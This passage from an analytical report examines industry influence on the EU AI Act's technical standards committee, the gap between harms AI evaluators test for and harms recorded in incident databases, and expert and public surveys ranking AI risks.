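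The Commission's request already names the broad classes of harm, so JTC 21 cannot remove discrimination from the main list the way the drafters of the EU code did. But it can still make a harm count for less, probably most powerfully through its definition of risk. The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, while international standards have generally treated risk as a threat to the organisation.

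Suppose a fault in a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year and costs each of them €3,000. The company expects to lose €50,000 a year from complaints and lost sales if it leaves the fault alone, and a repair would cost €200,000. A company that counts only risks to itself will not fix the tool, while one that counts the applicants' €3 million loss will. The estimated harm differs by a factor of sixty depending on how the company defines risk, but under either definition it could truthfully say that it had assessed the risk of discrimination.

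The committee also decides whether a provision is a requirement or a recommendation. Only requirements help a company gain the presumption of compliance. An expert quoted anonymously in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) said that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying had often limited international AI standards to recommendations.

The Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but does not specify how much bias that allows. Standards committees tend to address such questions by prescribing a procedure. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step and still sell a harmful system. Gornet (2025) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*,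 that standards bodies stay general to avoid hard choices about values. The main JTC 21 standard may therefore largely repeat existing ethics charters and law.

This vagueness may be prudent. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and a court has to judge them. That is a good reason for a standard not to set a single permitted level of bias, but a weaker reason for it to leave out measurement. A standard could require the maker of a hiring tool to compare selection rates by age and disability, as well as by sex and race, and leave a court to decide whether any difference was unlawful.

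The Commission's checklist may also influence how much weight each harm gets. In it, the Commission asks for reproducible tests that can verify compliance objectively. Such tests make a standard easier to enforce but favour harms that are easy to measure.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory built its own list, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It also included people whom others had described as members and a few found through conference profiles and similar pages.

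Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online. That is too confident, because consultants sell their expertise and so have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership. The Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered. If the number was 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 experts missing from the list came from companies or consultancies,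 to 68%, if all of them did.

The European Commission has described the membership in two different ways. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, it acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered, and outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results.

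The two counts may differ because membership changed between them or because the questionnaire classed consultants as independents. Moving Corporate Europe Observatory's 24 consultants out of the business category cuts the business share from 55% to 38%. Whether that is reasonable depends on who pays the consultants, who do not have to declare their clients publicly.

A head count is also a poor measure of power, because consumer and trade union bodies can join the discussions but only national delegations vote. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, the European consumer group ANEC describes being able to contribute but not vote. The national committees behind those delegations also lean towards business. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee, and that two of the British committee's 89 members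 came from civil society.

A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make similar points in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegations must present the position their national committee agreed, which limits what they can do alone, but they can influence how the committee reaches that position.

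Very few members write the standards. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. The overall percentages would be the same whether those five all worked for large companies or included the committee's most determined campaigners.

Groups outside big business also hold some of the important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

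### What people inside the committee report

For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended JTC 21 meetings and interviewed 16 standards experts. The interviewees' experiences of the work varied with whom they represented, but they agreed that the procedures were hard to understand and that too few experts worked on AI standards.

In a thesis that develops this research, Gornet reports that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and campaigners struggled to find the time and money to take part. Many of the technical specialists were unsure how to handle the Act's concern with ethics and fundamental rights, and they were under pressure to deliver standards quickly. This suggests that a harm such as discrimination could get a weak standard even if no one opposes a strong one, because the people who understand it best may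 be absent and those who do take part may not know what to write.

The interviews are limited evidence of influence. Sixteen people cannot represent a committee of more than 200, and an interviewee whose proposal failed may blame a rival's resources when the proposal was poor. The finding about teams is still credible because it concerns how people work and does not depend on guessing their motives.

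Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, are more critical, though their report presents an argument rather than interview findings. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they think well-resourced companies can steer the content of standards and weaken protection for the people affected. They would leave CEN and CENELEC in charge of standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. Where the interests of companies and the public directly conflict, they would have the Commission oversee more open drafting of "common specifications", which the Act already allows.

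Their division of labour makes sense, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. But companies would still apply pressure if the Commission were in charge. They lobbied hard over the EU code, whose drafting the Commission's AI Office oversaw.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI. Europe often adopts standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Gornet reports that about 35% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's from IEC. Under an agreement between ISO and CEN, Europe should adopt ISO standards unchanged if possible. European consumer and union groups have no automatic right to take part in writing ISO standards.

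The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, seemed to meet that requirement. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was editing JTC 21's work on the same subject.

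Other members of JTC 21 objected that the standard dealt with organisations, while the Act dealt with products. Members also argued over the standard's definition of risk, which the same expert said would have let companies inappropriately balance human rights against profit. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and departing from the rest. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act because its concept of risk and its overall aim differed from the Act's.

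Companies pressed for a text that would have given less weight to harm to the public, and they did not get it. This is evidence that industry tried to influence the standard, but also that the safeguards worked. It does not show that AI companies invented the definition to suit themselves. Gornet notes that ISO's idea of quality management, which centres on business expectations, goes back to ISO 9001, a general standard unrelated to AI. A company might also favour an existing international standard to avoid having to follow two different ones.

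Some interviewees suspected that large companies had caused the delay on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced documents that prove it. European experts could also have caused the delay by refusing an unsuitable text.

### The Commission's defence and the Ombudsman's decision

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended the process, arguing that companies must take part because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude anyone who works for a maker of AI systems.

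The Commission says it watches the work closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not vote or write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. The Commission will carry out the final review itself, whereas for earlier standards it used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has its own people in JTC 21.

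The Commission also funds some of the weaker participants. Each year it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million and the trade union confederation €366,000, though these sums cover all their standards work, not only AI.

This is a substantial answer to the charge that the Commission lets companies write the law unsupervised, but it has two weak points. First, the Commission cannot see who employs the drafters, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each of them. Officials could notice a bad sentence without knowing that one company's employees had proposed it from four different countries.

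In its review, the Commission can reject a standard that conflicts with the Act, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, but it says it has no power to interfere in technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements. Where the Act is vague, a strict standard and a lenient one might both pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed people involved in developing the standards, concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the political questions the law leaves open.

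Faster drafting adds to the problem. CEN and CENELEC have sped up some drafts by cutting steps and using fewer drafters, while keeping the public comment stage. The law firm CMS reports that these drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters expect the change to do serious harm. In a smaller group, each remaining member has more influence, regardless of employer.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work meaningfully before approving it, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also suggested several ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more transparent.

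This decision should be taken seriously, since Anjinho's office could inspect documents that campaigners cannot see. But the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct. An official can supervise a committee properly without knowing that a company has persuaded it to adopt a weaker clause, so we cannot infer from the decision whether that happened.

### Wider studies of AI policy

To study industry influence on AI policy more broadly, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried about absent or weak regulation, and also about rules that over-emphasise some goals at the expense of others, which is close to the problem of misplaced weights among harms.

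| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers show only how many experts thought of each channel and don't measure how much it changed policy. Lobbying may be rarer than agenda-setting but more effective, or it may be easier to recognise.

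Agenda-setting deserves the most attention when the question is which harms to test. A company that lobbies against a proposed bias test has to argue against it, and its opponents can answer. If the first draft never mentions bias, the company doesn't have to argue, and whoever wants a bias test has to make the case for adding one. Shrishak described this advantage in standards work, where drafting often begins with an open call for contributions and a company can submit its internal policy. Much of JTC 21's work also began from existing material. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the committee's planned standards closely resembled international ones.

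A foundation or campaign group that drafts the first test for a harm gains the same advantage.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of capture. The sample is useful for listing the methods that companies reportedly use, but not for estimating how common they are. Journalists write about lobbying when it is secret, expensive or successful, and seldom about a company that asked for a change and didn't get it. Several articles may also cover the same event. Each coded instance shows that a reporter's account fits a definition of capture, which is weaker than evidence that a rule changed. Standards work will be especially scarce in such a sample if reporters cannot get the minutes of meetings.

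### When participation changes the rules

Older research comes closer to connecting participation with results. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of companies in several countries to study who gets their way in global standard-setting. European companies tended to do better than American ones in ISO and IEC, which Büthe and Mattli attributed to how countries organise standard-setting domestically. A European company usually worked through a single national body that passed on information early and spoke for the whole country, while American companies had to deal with many competing organisations.

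By this account, having good information at the right moment matters more than size, which fits what members of JTC 21 say about teams and experience. It also suggests why American multinationals would want seats on European national committees. The evidence is limited because the surveys relied on companies' own judgement of their influence. The conflicts were also mainly about which companies would bear the cost of adapting to a standard, and a win for German manufacturers over American ones need not hurt the public.

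Gornet describes how ISO approved Microsoft's document format in 2008, although it had already adopted a rival format backed by IBM. Critics alleged that companies had packed committees and bought votes. If they were right, the case shows that a company can manipulate a standards vote, though here it did so against another large technology company.

American agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared the proposed and final texts of more than 30 rules, along with almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, to see whether the rules had moved in the direction commenters wanted. Agencies tended to change rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

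This is much better evidence than an attendance list because it covers what people asked for and what they got. It cannot establish why the agencies agreed, because businesses may have sent better information and some of the changes they requested may have corrected real mistakes. The study also starts after an agency has made a proposal, so it misses any earlier influence on what the agency proposed.

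### Which findings amount to capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture requires evidence that an interested party deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

| Evidence | Did the text move towards the interested party? | Was the move against the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of JTC 21 | Not examined | Not examined |
| Push for ISO/IEC 42001 | No, the Commission ruled it unsuitable | It would have been, judged by the Act |
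| Google and Microsoft papers on the EU code | Yes, but nobody has shown that the papers caused it | Disputed |
| Büthe and Mattli's surveys | Yes, by the companies' own account | Not tested |
| Yackee and Yackee's comparison of rules | Yes, on average | Not tested |

None of the AI cases meets the whole standard. The ISO/IEC 42001 dispute has the clearest public interest, because the Act specifies whose risks count, but the attempt failed. Only the Yackees trace changes in rules to an interested group's requests, and the rules they studied were not about AI.

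The missing evidence on JTC 21 may well exist. A researcher who had the committee's successive drafts, the comments on each one and a record of who employed the commenters could use the Yackees' method to test whether companies influenced the standards, and might just as easily find that they did not. But CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating organisations. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would have to refuse requests for such documents because releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

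## What evaluators test compared with recorded harm

Outsiders can't read the drafts behind Europe's AI standards, but they can count the harms covered in public sources. Company documents and research papers show which harms get attention, and AI incident databases show which harms people have reported. The two counts differ a good deal, but each has large gaps, so the difference is hard to interpret.

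### Which harms get attention

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, measured attention to AI harms in two places. The first was the technical documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok. They searched these documents for keywords linked to harms such as hate speech, cyberattack and addiction, then read each match to check that the word had the relevant meaning. A harm counted if a document discussed it at all, even if the company had never tested for it.

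They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with cognitive and mental-health harms. These harms include addiction to chatbots and *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through leaving the work to AI. No paper dealt with deskilling. More than 2,000 of the papers concerned AI safety in some form, so those 10 papers made up about 0.5% of safety research.

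The two largest subjects were false information and discrimination, which included hate speech. Malicious use came third, and violent, sexual or illegal content fourth. Discrimination had also featured in the companies' documents from the start. Researchers therefore give it plenty of attention, although governments have moved it down their lists and the leading companies have no threshold for it.

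Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the pattern:

- Companies give priority to harms that the law covers.
- They also have a commercial reason to fix whatever puts customers off, such as wrong answers and offensive content.
- Some harms are visible in a single piece of text, while dependence develops over many conversations.
- Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems on which they expect quick progress.
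- Academics follow the AI industry, which has the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

These explanations are plausible, but they rely heavily on the two researchers' own perceptions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right. New Chinese rules may test the first explanation, that the law drives testing. In 2026 China's internet regulator announced interim measures on human-like AI services, which cover mental risk assessments and limits on usage time. If the first explanation is right, Chinese developers should begin to report on dependence once the measures apply to them.

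A keyword search can miss research that uses other words. The published keyword list for this group of harms includes "mental", "well-being", "addiction" and "over-reliance", but not "suicide", "self-harm" or "sycophancy" (chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree). The search of conference papers used more specific terms, and there were too many papers to check by hand. Still, the search would have to be very poor to change the conclusion. Even if it missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true number would be 100, or about 5% of safety research.

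The finding about companies is more out of date. The GPT-5 document in the search dates from August 2025, two months before OpenAI published its tests for mental distress and emotional reliance. Those tests do not cover deskilling, for which there is some evidence. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance. In another study, of 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood code less well. However, most research on these harms relies on self-report surveys, which cannot show that AI caused them.

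### How databases record harm

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls it "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports".

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports of these incidents and assign each incident to one of the seven domains in the AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues adapted those domains from an earlier taxonomy and divided them into 24 subdomains. They also made a second taxonomy for causes, which records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A taxonomy made from published lists of risks can omit the same risks those lists omit. For example, only 7% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues drew on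 mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting.

The tracker also rates how severe each incident was. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it now uses 13 harm categories, including physical, financial and psychological harm, and five severity levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". One incident can fall into several categories.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) has the latest published breakdown by domain, based on the tracker's data of 10 June 2026. The last column of the table gives the closest subject in Chalkidis and Søgaard's search and that subject's rank among conference papers.

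| Domain | Incidents | Share | Closest research subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% | Malicious use (third) |
| System failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | Not searched |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | Discrimination and hate speech (top two); violent, sexual or illegal content (fourth) |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | False information (top two) |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | Not searched |
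| Human–computer interaction | 42 | 3% | Cognitive and mental health (last) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 24 | 2% | Not searched |

The human–computer interaction category covers over-reliance on AI and loss of autonomy. Its share of incidents is nearly six times the share of safety papers on cognitive and mental health, which supports Chalkidis and Søgaard's complaint. But that share is still small, so ranking harms by incident counts alone would also put these near the bottom.

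The mismatch is bigger than the first row suggests. Chalkidis and Søgaard's category of malicious use covers mainly weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. In the incident records, most malicious use is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed very few cases as cyberattacks. The published keyword list has no term for fraud or scams, so the search cannot show whether researchers neglect one of the most commonly recorded harms. The two counts also concern different technology. About half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, while the company documents mostly describe language models.

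The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger database that collects cases automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the cases come from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out events in which AI caused harm, called incidents, and events in which it plausibly could have, called hazards. By September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined. Because it includes hazards, the monitor can record some dangers before anyone is hurt, but only if a news outlet reports them.

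### Ranking harms by severity

Simple incident counts ignore severity. One recent batch from the AI Incident Database includes both a scam involving a fake picture of a missing puppy and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated, and each counts as one incident.

The tracker's severity ratings are meant to correct for this, but even people who read the same reports disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated 10 incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' agreed ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other, so a model is a reasonable substitute for one human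 reviewer, though this does not make the ratings reliable.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to rank harms using only judgements about which outcome is worse, not how much worse. They used 816 expert annotations from another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, each recording a kind of harm and a group that suffered it. They then put nine groups in an illustrative order that users could change, from artists at 1 to the general public at 9. A harm scores higher when it falls mostly on groups near the top of the order.

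They define the score as the area under a curve, which works out as

*score = (average rank of the groups harmed − ½) ÷ number of ranks*

A harm that affected only the general public would score (9 − ½) ÷ 9, or 0.94, and one that affected only artists would score 0.06. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

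Ranking outcomes still requires deciding how much worse one is than another. The score averages the ranks, so it treats every step in the order as equal, which is the kind of assumption the method was supposed to avoid. The illustration also ranks outcomes by who was harmed, not how badly, so an artist's death would count for less than a rumour that misled the public.

The order of the groups strongly affects the scores. Vei and colleagues calculated that physical harms could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 under different orders, as could political and economic harms. When they swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, the ranking of harms barely changed, which suggests that small disagreements about the order have little effect. People may also have larger disagreements, for example over whether harm to the public at large is worse than harm to vulnerable people.

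Giudici and colleagues applied this score to the MIT tracker, using its severity ratings instead of the order of groups. Malicious content scored highest for direct harm and environmental harm lowest. They also tried two measures based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. One of them exactly reversed the ranking of all ten harm categories.

The reversal happens because the Gini measures depend on how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels, whichever level they cluster at. On one of these measures, a category would score 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because nearly every incident has the lowest rating for it, a level that includes incidents with no reported environmental harm. It ranks first because the recorded incidents almost never involve it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does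 not in itself mean that a harm is severe or common. They still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when people plan how to reduce harm, but this does not follow from the measure.

### The news decides what gets recorded

All these methods start from incidents that somebody noticed and reported. In 1979 the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper coverage of causes of death with the number of deaths from each. Diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide did, yet newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, according to the passage quoted in *Charting Death*. Homicide therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles per death as disease. The articles about homicide were also more than twice as long as those about deaths from disease and accidents.

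Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, report on newer research which found that homicide and terrorism still overshadow chronic disease in the news, although chronic disease causes 70% of American deaths. Newspapers have good reasons to cover murders, and nobody expects their coverage to match the death statistics, but it becomes a problem when people use it to judge how common each cause of death is.

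Combs and Slovic could measure the bias because they had figures for deaths that did not come from newspapers. Most AI harms have no independent record like the one hospital samples provide for injuries from consumer products. Knowing about the bias is also not enough to correct it. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people misjudged how common various causes of death were, partly because they had heard far more about some than others, and they could not correct for this even when told to.

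One editor's choices can also change the figures. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Political manipulation was the second-largest group, with 25 incidents, and 14 of those came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press to find more. Without the Kosovo cases, political manipulation would have dropped to joint sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of frequency, and the search preserved cases that the international press had missed. It also suggests that there are many incidents elsewhere that nobody has looked for.

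The OECD's automated system avoids this kind of editorial choice but has other biases. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the system is likely to register later articles as a separate event. A later step merges similar events, but a story that stays in the news for months may still be counted more than once. The system also takes its summaries from the top-ranked news outlets in each country, so it still depends on what their editors choose to publish.

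Trends in recorded incidents are no more reliable as evidence of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year between 2021 and 2025. Cheap voice cloning makes a real increase likely. But the AI Incident Database (2026) wrote in an earlier roundup that scams are prominent in news reporting and therefore in the incidents it adds, so some of the growth may reflect journalists' interest.

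### Harms that leave no record

A harm is recorded as an incident only if it has a date, a victim and somebody who connects it to AI. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, so it does not capture harms that build up across many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives job loss as an example, and deskilling is another. A doctor may gradually get worse at spotting tumours without any single event to report. The count of 24 socioeconomic and environmental incidents is therefore a poor measure of how much harm of this kind AI does.

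Other harms have clear victims who never find out they were harmed. Suppose voice-cloning scams and biased hiring tools each seriously harm 10,000 people in a year. If the news covers one in 100 of the scam victims but only one in 10,000 of the rejected applicants, the database will hold 100 scams and one case of bias. Someone comparing the database with the large research literature on discrimination could conclude that researchers should study discrimination less, even though the two harms affected the same number of people.

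Harms that have not happened leave no record either. An AI-assisted pandemic would appear in the databases only after it had begun, when testing could no longer prevent it. Successful testing also prevents the incidents that would have shown it was needed. If evaluators find that a model gives useful help with nerve agents and the company fixes the problem, the incident count stays at zero. Heavy testing with no incidents is therefore consistent both with testing that worked and with a danger that never existed.

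Under-reporting hides real cases, so when a harm keeps appearing in the records and nobody tests for it, there is good reason to suspect a gap in testing. Some reports will be mistaken, and many entries rest on allegations, but dozens of independent cases are hard to dismiss. We can conclude much less when evaluators test heavily for a harm that the databases hardly mention, because the harm may be diffuse, hidden, prevented or still to come.

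Even a real gap between what evaluators test and recorded harm may not call for more testing. Scammers can clone voices with tools whose makers run no safety tests, so testing the leading companies' models for fraud might prevent little of it, and better checks by banks could do more. The gap also doesn't prove capture, since tests for dependence may be scarce because dependence is hard to measure.

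Agreement between the two counts would not be very reassuring. News coverage influences both evaluators and incident databases, so both could miss the same harm.

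## Surveys of experts and the public

Incident databases miss harms that are hidden, gradual or still to come. Researchers can compare these harms with recorded ones by asking experts how bad each could get. They have also asked the public what worries them most. When American officials compared their own ranking of pollution problems with the public's in 1987, they found that the government's efforts matched the public's ranking more closely than the officials' own.

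### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

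For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The team described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
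| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A risk can be catastrophic on this scale without killing anyone. The scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year.

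Experts gave two sets of answers. The first assumed that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and the second assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, which the team chose not to define further. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
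|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

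The interval shows how much the panel's average might have changed with a different draw of similar experts, not how far that average might be from the truth. The intervals for the top two risks overlap almost completely, so the panel did not clearly rank one above the other. The categories overlap as well. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what makes a model dangerous, whoever or whatever causes the damage, so an AI-designed disease could belong in both.

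Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into a total chance of catastrophe, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

They also write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. MIT's web summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this warning from its main takeaways and says that the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper's own discussion is not much more careful, since it says that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance as intolerable and cites American guidelines on dams. Engineers can check dam estimates against the record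 of earlier dams, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

Average severity can also hide what experts disagree about. One panellist put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe" for discrimination, which gives an average of 3.3 out of 5 and no chance of catastrophe. An expert who put 42.5 points on "negligible" and 57.5 on "catastrophic" would get the same average.

A more basic limitation is that the ranking covers expected harm but not the value of testing for it, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work or what they would cost. For example, competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to release AI before it is safe, is among the most severe risks on the list, but no test of a model can measure that race.

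### Who was on the panel, and how far they agreed

The team invited 826 people who were in its database or recommended by other experts, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Nearly four in five panellists who gave a region were from Europe or North America.

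Almost all the specialists on the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People tend to choose work they think is important, so such a panel probably leans towards concern, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. They chose specialists anyway because distinguishing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that a good general forecaster may lack.

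Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people claimed expertise in each. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, had the smallest group, so its result depends on the judgement of 34 people who had chosen to study the subject.

In one question, every expert chose three top concerns from the whole list, which avoided this problem. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Over-reliance on AI came eighth, although specialists had ranked it 20th for severity. Only a dozen or so votes separated first place from fifth.

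The experts still disagreed about severity after discussing it. Saeri and colleagues set no threshold for agreement on severity, and report that panellists differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable and who should act. They generally rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the makers of general-purpose models.

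The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting. Two of its employees are among the paper's nearly 200 authors, many of whom were panellists. The results don't seem to favour a bank's concerns, since fraud is not among the five most severe risks. But a sponsor who reviews a study's design can influence the questions without changing the answers, so it would help to know what the bank asked for.

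### What the public puts first

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe. The sample matched the national population by age, sex, income and region. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time and picked the more important one, and could add their own. The organisers ranked all 136 statements by how often participants picked them, then grouped them into 15 categories.

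The three highest-ranked categories were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how people control AI. Among the eleven categories about particular kinds of harm, misuse ranked first, followed by unreliable performance and then the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems taking over. Diversity and inclusion ranked fifth, effects on thinking skills ninth, and wellbeing tenth.

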